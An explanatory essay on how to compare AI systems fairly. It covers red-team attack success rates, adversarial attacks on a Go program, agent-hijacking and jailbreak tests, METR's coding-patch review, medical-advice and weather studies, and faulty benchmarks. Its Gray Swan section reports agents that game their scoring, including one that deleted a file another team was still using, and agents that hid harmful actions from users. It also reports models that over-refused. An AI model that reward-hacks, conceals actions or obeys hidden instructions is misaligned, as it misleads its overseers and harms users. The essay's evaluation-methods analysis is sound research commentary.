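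Uplift trials are slow to update. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, the experiments and the analysis could take weeks to months. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already available.

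## Red-team testing as a comparison

In red-team testing, people or programs search for inputs that make a system fail, and when they find a weak spot they keep probing it. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Most of the trials described so far instead estimate how well a system usually does on a set of tasks.

Ordinary trials and red-team tests can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose chatbot A gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary request in 1,000, at random. Chatbot B does so for only one in 100,000, but it fails every time a request contains a certain odd phrase. B is a hundred times safer for ordinary users, but an attacker who has found the phrase can make it fail every time, while A still fails one time in 1,000.

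Red-teamers search for the worst result among all the inputs an attacker could try, whereas an ordinary trial estimates the average result over the tasks that users bring. Sampling more ordinary tasks is a poor substitute for that search because the inputs that produce the worst results may almost never turn up by chance.

### KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays better than any person when it has enough time to search. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program practised against a frozen copy of KataGo, then won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

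The adversary was not a strong Go player. Human amateurs could beat it but lose to KataGo, yet it beats KataGo, so no single rating per player can describe all three results. KataGo's high rating still predicted its results against opponents who were trying to play good Go. Many millions of games of self-play in training had not removed the flaw. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the adversary's approach and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

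In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs: extra training on positions from the original attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different kind of neural network. Some worked against the attacks already known, but newly trained adversaries won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three repaired programs. A developer who had tested a repair only against the old adversary could easily have concluded that the problem was solved. A developer who compares a chatbot before and after a safety update by replaying old attacks could make the same mistake.

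### From one failure to a rate

A single successful attack proves that a failure is possible, without a reference system or a large sample, and shows the developer what to repair. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-team testing has only this purpose. Their criticism concerns the use of failure counts to claim that one system is safer than another.

The usual summary measure is the attack success rate, the share of an adversary's goals that a judge accepts as achieved. A goal might be to get an answer to a particular harmful request. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attempts, and an attacker may make hundreds of attempts at each goal.

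The success rate of attacks can vary enormously depending on whether it is calculated per attempt or per model. In spring 2025, Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a public competition with the British AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, or in about 3.4% of attempts. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a success rate of 100% for what seems to be the same competition, presumably because participants eventually broke every model. A per-attempt rate from one competition therefore isn't directly comparable to a per-model rate from another.

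A fair comparison of attack success rates requires the same goals, the same number of attempts at each goal, the same rule for what counts as success, and a judge that is equally accurate on both systems. The two rates estimate the same quantity, or estimand, only if all these conditions hold.

### The same goals

Giving every model the same list of harmful requests doesn't guarantee that the first condition is met, because the list itself can be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that Chu and colleagues had written to break AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that of the ten requests in the political activities category, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

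Chu and colleagues reported success rates of over 80% in that category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Helpful answers to harmless questions count as successful attacks, so a model that refuses those questions looks safer. This error applies to every model on the list, but it still favours the ones that refuse too much.

A model can score 0% on attack success by refusing everything, so a ranking on that score also needs a measure of usefulness. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the time in a test for false statements. The refusals avoided errors but made the models much less useful.

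### The same number of attempts

If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their method of getting a model to comply with harmful requests, compared with 31% for an earlier method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% counted the best of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% counted a single response. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The new method may still be better, but these figures can't establish that.

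The same formula shows how the comparison between two systems depends on the attacker's patience.

| Attempts at each goal | Success against a system with a 1% chance per attempt | Success against a system with a 0.1% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 392 | 98% | 32% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | 99% |

The second system is ten times safer against someone who tries once, but the two systems hardly differ against a program that tries 5,000 times. The top rows are relevant if a company blocks an account after a few suspicious requests. The lower rows are relevant for an open model running on the attacker's own computer, where nobody can limit the number of attempts.

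The formula assumes that every goal has the same chance of success, which real goals don't. If one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after 392. Systems with the same one-attempt rate can therefore have very different rates over repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% across most settings, while the rate over 49 attempts rose considerably. Under some settings, more requests had a small chance of success instead of none. A tester who wants to know how often persistent attackers succeed has to run repeated attempts, because that rate can't be calculated from the one-attempt average.

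Attacks can also be compared with simply repeating the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of Chu and colleagues' unaltered requests 50 times to a small version of Llama 2, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attack methods on the same model. The best reached 88% with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two groups used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best method beats repetition. However, several elaborate methods apparently did worse than repetition.

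### The same success rule and an equally accurate judge

A red-team attack may count as successful when the model agrees to a harmful request, gives useful details, or completes a harmful action. In a later Gray Swan competition, an attack on an AI agent counted only if the agent did something harmful and also hid it from the user. Gray Swan reports 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting the same attempts without the concealment requirement could not have lowered these rates and might have raised them.

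Judges introduce further error even when the rule is clear. Two systems that both have a true success rate of 50% can appear to have rates of 60% and 46%, even if the judge is right 80% of the time on each. This happens when the judge accepts different shares of real successes and of failures for one system than for the other. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference.

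If testers know the two shares for each system, they can work back to the true rate, α:

α = (measured rate − share of failures accepted) ÷ (share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted)

If the judge accepts 90% of the real successes against the first system and 30% of the failures, this is (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30), or 50%. With shares of 76% and 16% for the second system, it is (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16), also 50%. To learn the shares, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each system separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance in this way and say that jailbreaking studies rarely do it. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse.)

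They also cite a real instance of unequal errors. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of behaving safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

False alarms matter most when attacks seldom succeed. Suppose a judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 2% of failed ones as successes. If 1% of attacks on a system succeed, the measured rate will be about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the reported successes will be mistakes. A perfectly secure system would have a measured rate of 2%. When success rates are this low, improving the judge helps more than adding attempts.

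### What a clean result shows

Sometimes testers try many attacks and none succeeds. If the true chance per attempt is p, the probability of seeing no success in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3 ÷ n

If 300 attempts all fail, the attack success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would still be almost certain to succeed within 392 attempts. To put the rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the testers would need about 30,000 failed attempts.

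The rule assumes independent attempts. Three hundred variations on one idea may provide little more information than a few different ideas would. The bound also applies only to the kind of adversary that made the attempts. The Go programs that lost to a new adversary had produced clean results against the old one, and more games against the old one would only have tightened a bound that didn't cover the new one.

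Testers of AI models often have little time to search for problems. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some outside testers get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Several testers may also have to share one connection with a usage cap. If one company gives testers three days and another gives them a month, a clean result for the first company's model is weaker evidence than a clean result for the second's.

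One solution is to report the effort along with the result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to make each of four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These figures are more useful than calling a model "secure", because readers can compare them with what a serious attacker might have to spend. They cover only the attacks FAR.AI knew of, so a better attack could cost less.

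### CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 tested the Chinese model's safeguards as well as its capabilities. One part concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks in 12 combinations of malicious task and hiding place. For each model and combination, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured that attack's success rate on a separate set.

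This is a good design for a worst-case comparison. Using one fixed attack for all models would have favoured any model whose weakness lay elsewhere. Choosing the best attack on the same scenarios used for the final score would have inflated its success rate, because an attack can do well on a particular set of scenarios by chance.

None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more rounds of this search than other open models but fewer than the closed American ones, a difference the public attacks had not revealed. Developers can train their models to resist public attacks, much as they can train on public benchmark questions, so the tailored search is probably a better guide to what a determined attacker could do. It is also narrower, since CAISI ran it on only one malicious task and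 one hiding place, with five runs.

To test for misuse, CAISI gave the models 30 openly malicious cyber requests, both plainly and with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. A ranking based only on the 30 requests would not have reflected this. The sample is also small enough that a model could refuse all 30 requests and still have a true compliance rate of almost 10%.

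CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. In both biology and cyber, the jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attack can count as successful because the model complied and still leave the attacker worse off. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones. That test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so it can't show how helpful the answers would have been.

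CAISI deliberately tested the models under unequal conditions. The American models had the outer safeguards that ordinary customers get, such as separate programs that block dangerous requests, while the open models had none, as if someone were hosting them privately. A government can use the results to judge which product is easier to misuse as supplied, but not which model is better at refusing by itself. CAISI says that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. It treats its figures for open models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them, because anyone who runs an open model can also remove its trained refusals.

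### Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, news outlets reported the launch of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking that shows much larger differences between models. It covers 17 benchmarks and keeps the test items private. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the results for cheating and for hidden instructions, the same kind of attack as in CAISI's hijacking test. The tracker also includes results from a public competition in November.

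| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | Compromised within 15 attacks |
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Share of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios |
| November competition | 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra) | 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) | Successes per attempt |

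Nvidia's Nemotron comes last in two of these rows, with 94.3% in one and 11.4% in the other. These figures are closer than they look because the 11.4% is the chance of success in a single attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 84% of the time. Gray Swan's 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse is also a single-attempt rate. It is slightly lower than Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% on hidden instructions, but over 15 independent attempts it would grow to 19%. The two tests also have different goals, so the numbers don't show which model is more secure.

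In the hidden-instructions row, the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too wide to come from ordinary judging errors. However, a few mistaken verdicts could reverse the order of Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%).

The competition's rates have a different weakness, as they average over people of very different skill. The overall success rate of 2.8% per attempt covers all 4,508 participants, of whom only 1,179, about a quarter, ever succeeded. A company worried about skilled attackers would learn more from the success rate of the best fifty participants on each model. CAISI, which has worked with Gray Swan on an earlier competition, values such contests for showing how systems hold up under adversarial pressure. They are probably better at producing new attacks than at producing comparable rates.

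Cheating, also called reward hacking, is a separate matter because it involves no attacker. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and records how often they satisfy the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

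With only 25 scenarios, a single scenario can account for a small difference between models. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others averages 0.8%, which is GPT-6.2 Astra's score. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, about what a model would average by always cheating in one scenario. The order of the leading models might therefore change if one or two scenarios were different. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average of 62.8%, however, requires cheating in at least 16 of the 25.

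These rates also matter for other head-to-head evaluations, since a model that cheats can win a coding contest without being better at coding. METR had found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. Gray Swan's rate for the later GPT-6.2 Sol is only 1.1%. OpenAI may have reduced the behaviour between versions, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not offer the kinds of loophole the older model used. Running both versions on both sets of tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

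Cheating is also difficult to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at recognising it, and proposes planting known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. This removes most of the judging error, but it measures only a model's willingness to use the planted loopholes. When CAISI looked for cheating in its own past evaluations, it used an AI tool to search the records and had people confirm each case. It warned that the benchmarks had covered different models and different numbers of runs, so its findings show that cheating happened but do not rank the models by how often they cheat.

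Gray Swan sells software that protects AI systems from attacks, which gives it a commercial interest in alarming results. It has also developed 12 further safety tests with Nvidia. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls the conclusions. Nvidia ranked last on hidden instructions, which is at least some evidence that the partnership didn't bias the ranking in Nvidia's favor.

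## When results hold outside the trial and when they do not

During a trial, the evaluator decides who uses the systems, which tasks they are tested on and what counts as success. Any of these can change in ordinary use, so even a fair comparison may not reliably show which system works better there.

### From passing tests to merging code

Automated tests decide most coding contests. On SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a report of a fault in an open-source project and writes a code change, or patch, which succeeds if it passes a set of tests. In the real project, a maintainer would review the patch before adding it to the project. Maintainers also want code that is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and doesn't break anything else.

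In March 2026, METR published a study of how much these two standards differ. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. Some rejections therefore reflect the reviewer's taste more than the quality of the code. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a merge rate of 34% has an adjusted rate of 50%.

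Even after this adjustment, the merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported fault even though they passed the tests. The opposite error seems rarer. METR had the maintainers review failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one where the tests had rejected a good patch.

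The size of the gap is less certain than METR's confidence intervals suggest, because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from 47 human patches, so its 95% margin is about 13 points either way. The two gaps imply an average benchmark score of about 58% and an unadjusted merge rate of about 23%. With those figures, the adjusted gap would be about 16 points if maintainers would really accept 55% of such patches, and about 30 points if they would accept 81%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes do, the models' true merge rates are lower than the adjusted ones.

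METR warns that the gap does not prove that the models cannot write code that maintainers would merge. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the style problems. But the study was lenient towards the models in one way, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, even though real projects often require tests.

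Losses can differ between models, so the benchmark may not rank them correctly, as it would if every model lost the same 24 points. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 60, 61 and 63 reviewed patches that passed the tests, which makes the models look equal. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in code quality, so a project choosing between them would have learned more from the maintainers than from the tests.

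METR also found that benchmark scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, but this is weak evidence that the gap between them is growing. The difference wasn't significant at the 5% level, and it fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that led the field at their release. The gap itself makes it a little less surprising that experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI.

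### Medical advice and the people who ask for it

Changing the user can matter even more than changing the standard. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that used ten patient scenarios written by doctors, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

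The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different AI model, and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
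| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop in the table probably comes largely from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out symptoms that the model needed. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the same brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

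The second drop happened because participants didn't recognise the right answer when they saw it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with AI. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and only 43% of all answers were correct. The uplift trial thus found that giving people these models made them worse at identifying conditions, whereas comparing the models directly with the control group would have led an evaluator to conclude that AI was far better at it.

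Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. If the models named more when they worked alone, they had more chances to be right. They also received the full written scenario, whereas in conversations they received only what the participant typed. But neither point explains why the control group did better, because the same scoring applied to its answers.

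Two tests without human participants failed to predict the result. Bean and colleagues tried the models on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

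The participants weren't ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might be too frightened to. The trial also used models from autumn 2024, which are now old. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, could avoid much of the first drop, but we couldn't tell from a higher exam score whether people would follow its advice.

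### Weather forecasts on record-breaking days

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, whereas conventional models calculate forecasts from the physics of the atmosphere. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all of 2020, two of the AI models, GraphCast and Fuxi, forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts). All three AI models forecast wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times.

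The researchers then looked only at records, meaning temperatures or wind speeds beyond anything seen in that place and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. For these records, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The AI models predicted heat records that were too cool and cold records that were too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data. Records are so rare that these errors barely affected the averages for the year.

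The result seems not to have transferred, though that conclusion depends partly on how one scores the forecasts. If an evaluator measures errors only on days when a record occurred, a model gains by predicting records too often, because its false alarms fall on days the evaluator left out. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues knew about it and also tried selecting the days when a model forecast a record. They report that HRES still performed better.

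Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose team included the lead researcher of the earlier study, returned to the question in October in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with three AI models on the weather of 2022 and scored the same forecasts in several ways. Suppose a town's record is 35°C. A forecast of 34°C is a miss if the temperature reaches 36°C, and a forecast of 36°C is a false alarm if the temperature reaches only 34°C. The squared error on record days is 4 for the miss and excludes the false alarm, because no record was set. A different score, which counts errors beyond the record temperature on all days, gives 1 for the miss and 3 for the false alarm.

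HRES was generally the best model on the first score. An AI model called Aurora was generally the best on the second, where HRES did much worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. How often each model forecast a heat record shows why.

| For every 100 heat records that occurred | HRES | Aurora |
|---|---|---|
| Records forecast correctly | 53 | 27 |
| Records missed | 47 | 73 |
| False alarms | 99 | 11 |

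HRES correctly forecast 26 more records than Aurora but raised 88 more false alarms. For someone who only needs to know whether a record will occur, HRES is therefore the better choice if a miss does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for a hospital preparing for a heatwave, but it may not be for a city that would have to close its schools at every alarm.

Biegert and colleagues also measured separately how much information the forecasts contained and how well calibrated they were, meaning whether they predicted extremes about as strongly and as often as extremes occurred. The forecasts contained similar amounts of information about records, and most of the difference between the models came from calibration. An AI model trained to minimise its average squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record. A user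 could correct for some of this, for example by issuing a warning when Aurora's forecast comes close to the record without passing it.

Newer AI models produce dozens of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of one. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It used the Brier score, the average of (forecast probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a record occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For forecasts made three days ahead, the AI models' scores for heat records were 24% and 21% better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI models.

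Part of that lead came from using the raw physics-based ensemble, since weather services usually correct such forecasts statistically before publishing them. When Wessel and colleagues applied a standard correction, the physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models did. Its Brier score improved by 14%, which reduced the AI models' lead but did not eliminate it.

The ranking also depended on which record of the weather the researchers treated as true. They used two reconstructions of 2022's weather, which contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records but had only 317,000 in common. The AI models won clearly on the reconstruction that resembled the data used in their final training, and had mixed results on the other. They won again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although by a smaller margin for forecasts three days ahead. The station comparison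 makes the result more convincing because neither AI model had trained directly on those measurements.

The failure on record heat is therefore limited to one kind of AI model and is partly due to one way of scoring that model. Wessel and colleagues tested only one year and one variable, so their results don't show how well the newer models predict record cold and wind.

### Breast screening in Sweden

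A promising early result held up in the MASAI trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

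*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. A later analysis found 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading work for the radiologists, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose the number of interval cancers as their main outcome. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next screening or within two years.

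Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less work for radiologists, who are in short supply. The researchers decided beforehand to accept an interval-cancer rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so the trial showed that AI-supported reading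 was not inferior by this standard. The interval also includes 1, so the trial didn't show that AI reduced the number of interval cancers.

The upper limit of 1.18 is close to the margin, even with 106,000 women, because only about 175 of them had an interval cancer. The 20% margin is a value judgment. At the control group's rate, it would allow about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened, which the researchers considered an acceptable risk. With a 15% margin, the trial would have been inconclusive.

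The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. With AI, it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% because screening found more cancers, some of which may have been harmless. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the extra detection was a real benefit, since most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The final results fit this view, because the rise in sensitivity held for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began.

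The MASAI trial was closer to clinical practice than an exam is. The women were attending their usual screening, the radiologists were doing their usual work, and the outcome was one that patients care about. But expert users alone don't guarantee success. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. MASAI's software offered advice and also decided which mammograms got a second reader. The benefit of that decision didn't depend on radiologists agreeing with the software, which may be one reason the arrangement worked.

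### Do contests and benchmarks agree?

If vote-based contests and benchmarks ranked models in the same order, each would be some evidence that the other's results transfer. Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, which is 1 when one measure rises in exact proportion to the other and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A high correlation can be weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on which models researchers include.

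Suppose a contest and a benchmark measure the same ability on the same scale, each with its own independent error of equal size. Then

correlation = variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of error)

If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 100 points and each measure's error has a standard deviation of 30, the correlation between the two measures is 0.92. Among the best models, whose abilities might have a standard deviation of only 20 points, the correlation is 0.31. The two measures can therefore agree well across strong and weak models but still disagree about which of the top five to buy. For example, the high rank correlation between Xu and colleagues' AI-judged tournament and Arena's human votes came from 20 models that ranged from weak to strong. The tournament and Arena also both measured preference, so their correlation is only weak evidence of agreement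 with tests that have correct answers.

Contests and benchmarks often measure different abilities. In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a version of Arena where doctors and other clinicians ask their own medical questions. By November 2025, the site had 1,571 votes on 12 models. Only a third of the questions were about medical facts or evidence, like those in exam-style benchmarks such as MedQA. In the rest, clinicians asked for help with tasks such as choosing treatments, diagnosing particular patients or writing to them. About a fifth of the conversations included more than one question.

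The results also differed from what a test of reasoning might suggest. GPT-4o was rated 1,103, while o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason through difficult problems, was rated 981. A gap of that size means clinicians would prefer GPT-4o in about two thirds of decisive contests. GPT-4o may have been more useful for the questions clinicians asked, or it may have presented its answers better. Clinicians gave a reason for 153 votes, citing depth and detail in about a third of them and accuracy in only about a fifth.

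Wu and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, and the new ratings correlated at 0.96 with the old ones. That suggests style wasn't the main cause of the overall order, but some models moved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 50 points, and it had also risen when Arena made a similar adjustment. Most ratings have margins of error of 30 to 60 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. The votes also don't show whether the advice was correct. Clinicians are better able than most people to notice a mistake, but half of the votes took less than 55 seconds.

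MedArena is probably a better guide than MedQA to which model a doctor would like to use. It is a poor guide to which model the public should use, because clinicians know which details to include and can recognise a bad suggestion, while participants in the medical-advice trial had trouble doing either.

### When the benchmark is at fault

A contest and a benchmark can also disagree because the benchmark contains mistakes. When OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, it encouraged developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. It withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

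An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and identified 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so if the filter overlooked any faults, the true share is higher. Checking a random sample of those tasks would have shown roughly how many it missed.

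Some of the faults lower scores and others raise them. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject correct solutions. Some instructions omit necessary information or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions, which is closer to the problem that METR's maintainers found in SWE-bench Verified.

Broken tasks distort comparisons most near the top of the ranking. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. If 249 are broken, 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For about 69 of the broken tasks, the fault the engineers cited most often was overly lenient tests. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault. It may have guessed what the tests checked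 for, or reproduced the project's real solution from its training data. A small lead at this level could therefore reflect luck or memorization more than programming skill.

Running every model in the same harness, as the Center for AI Safety does on this benchmark, doesn't correct for faulty tasks. The faults are the same for all models, but some models may be better at guessing unstated requirements. A large gap, such as 23% against 80%, is still good evidence of progress. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so an outside group should repeat the audit. Ideally, it would rescore several companies' models on only the sound tasks to see whether their ranking changes.

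### Making results more likely to hold

Keeping tasks private seems to help, since the gap between open and closed models was larger on private benchmarks than on public ones. But privacy only guards against memorisation. Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios that no model could have memorised, and the models did very well on them alone but worse when people used them. A private set also has to include the cases that matter most. The weather of 2020 was new to the AI models in Zhang and colleagues' study, yet the average over that year hid their difficulty with record-breaking weather. An evaluator who cares about rare events should collect enough of them to report a separate score.

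Private tasks also need an outside check. If a third of a public benchmark's tasks can be faulty without most users noticing, the same could happen in a set that outsiders cannot see. Having several experts attempt each task, or review it before seeing the official solution, would catch many of the faults that OpenAI found.

Prospective trials provide stronger evidence because researchers set the main outcome in advance and then observe real users. In the medical-advice trial, neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do. The MASAI researchers chose their outcome and 20% margin beforehand, so they couldn't switch to whichever measure made the software look best.

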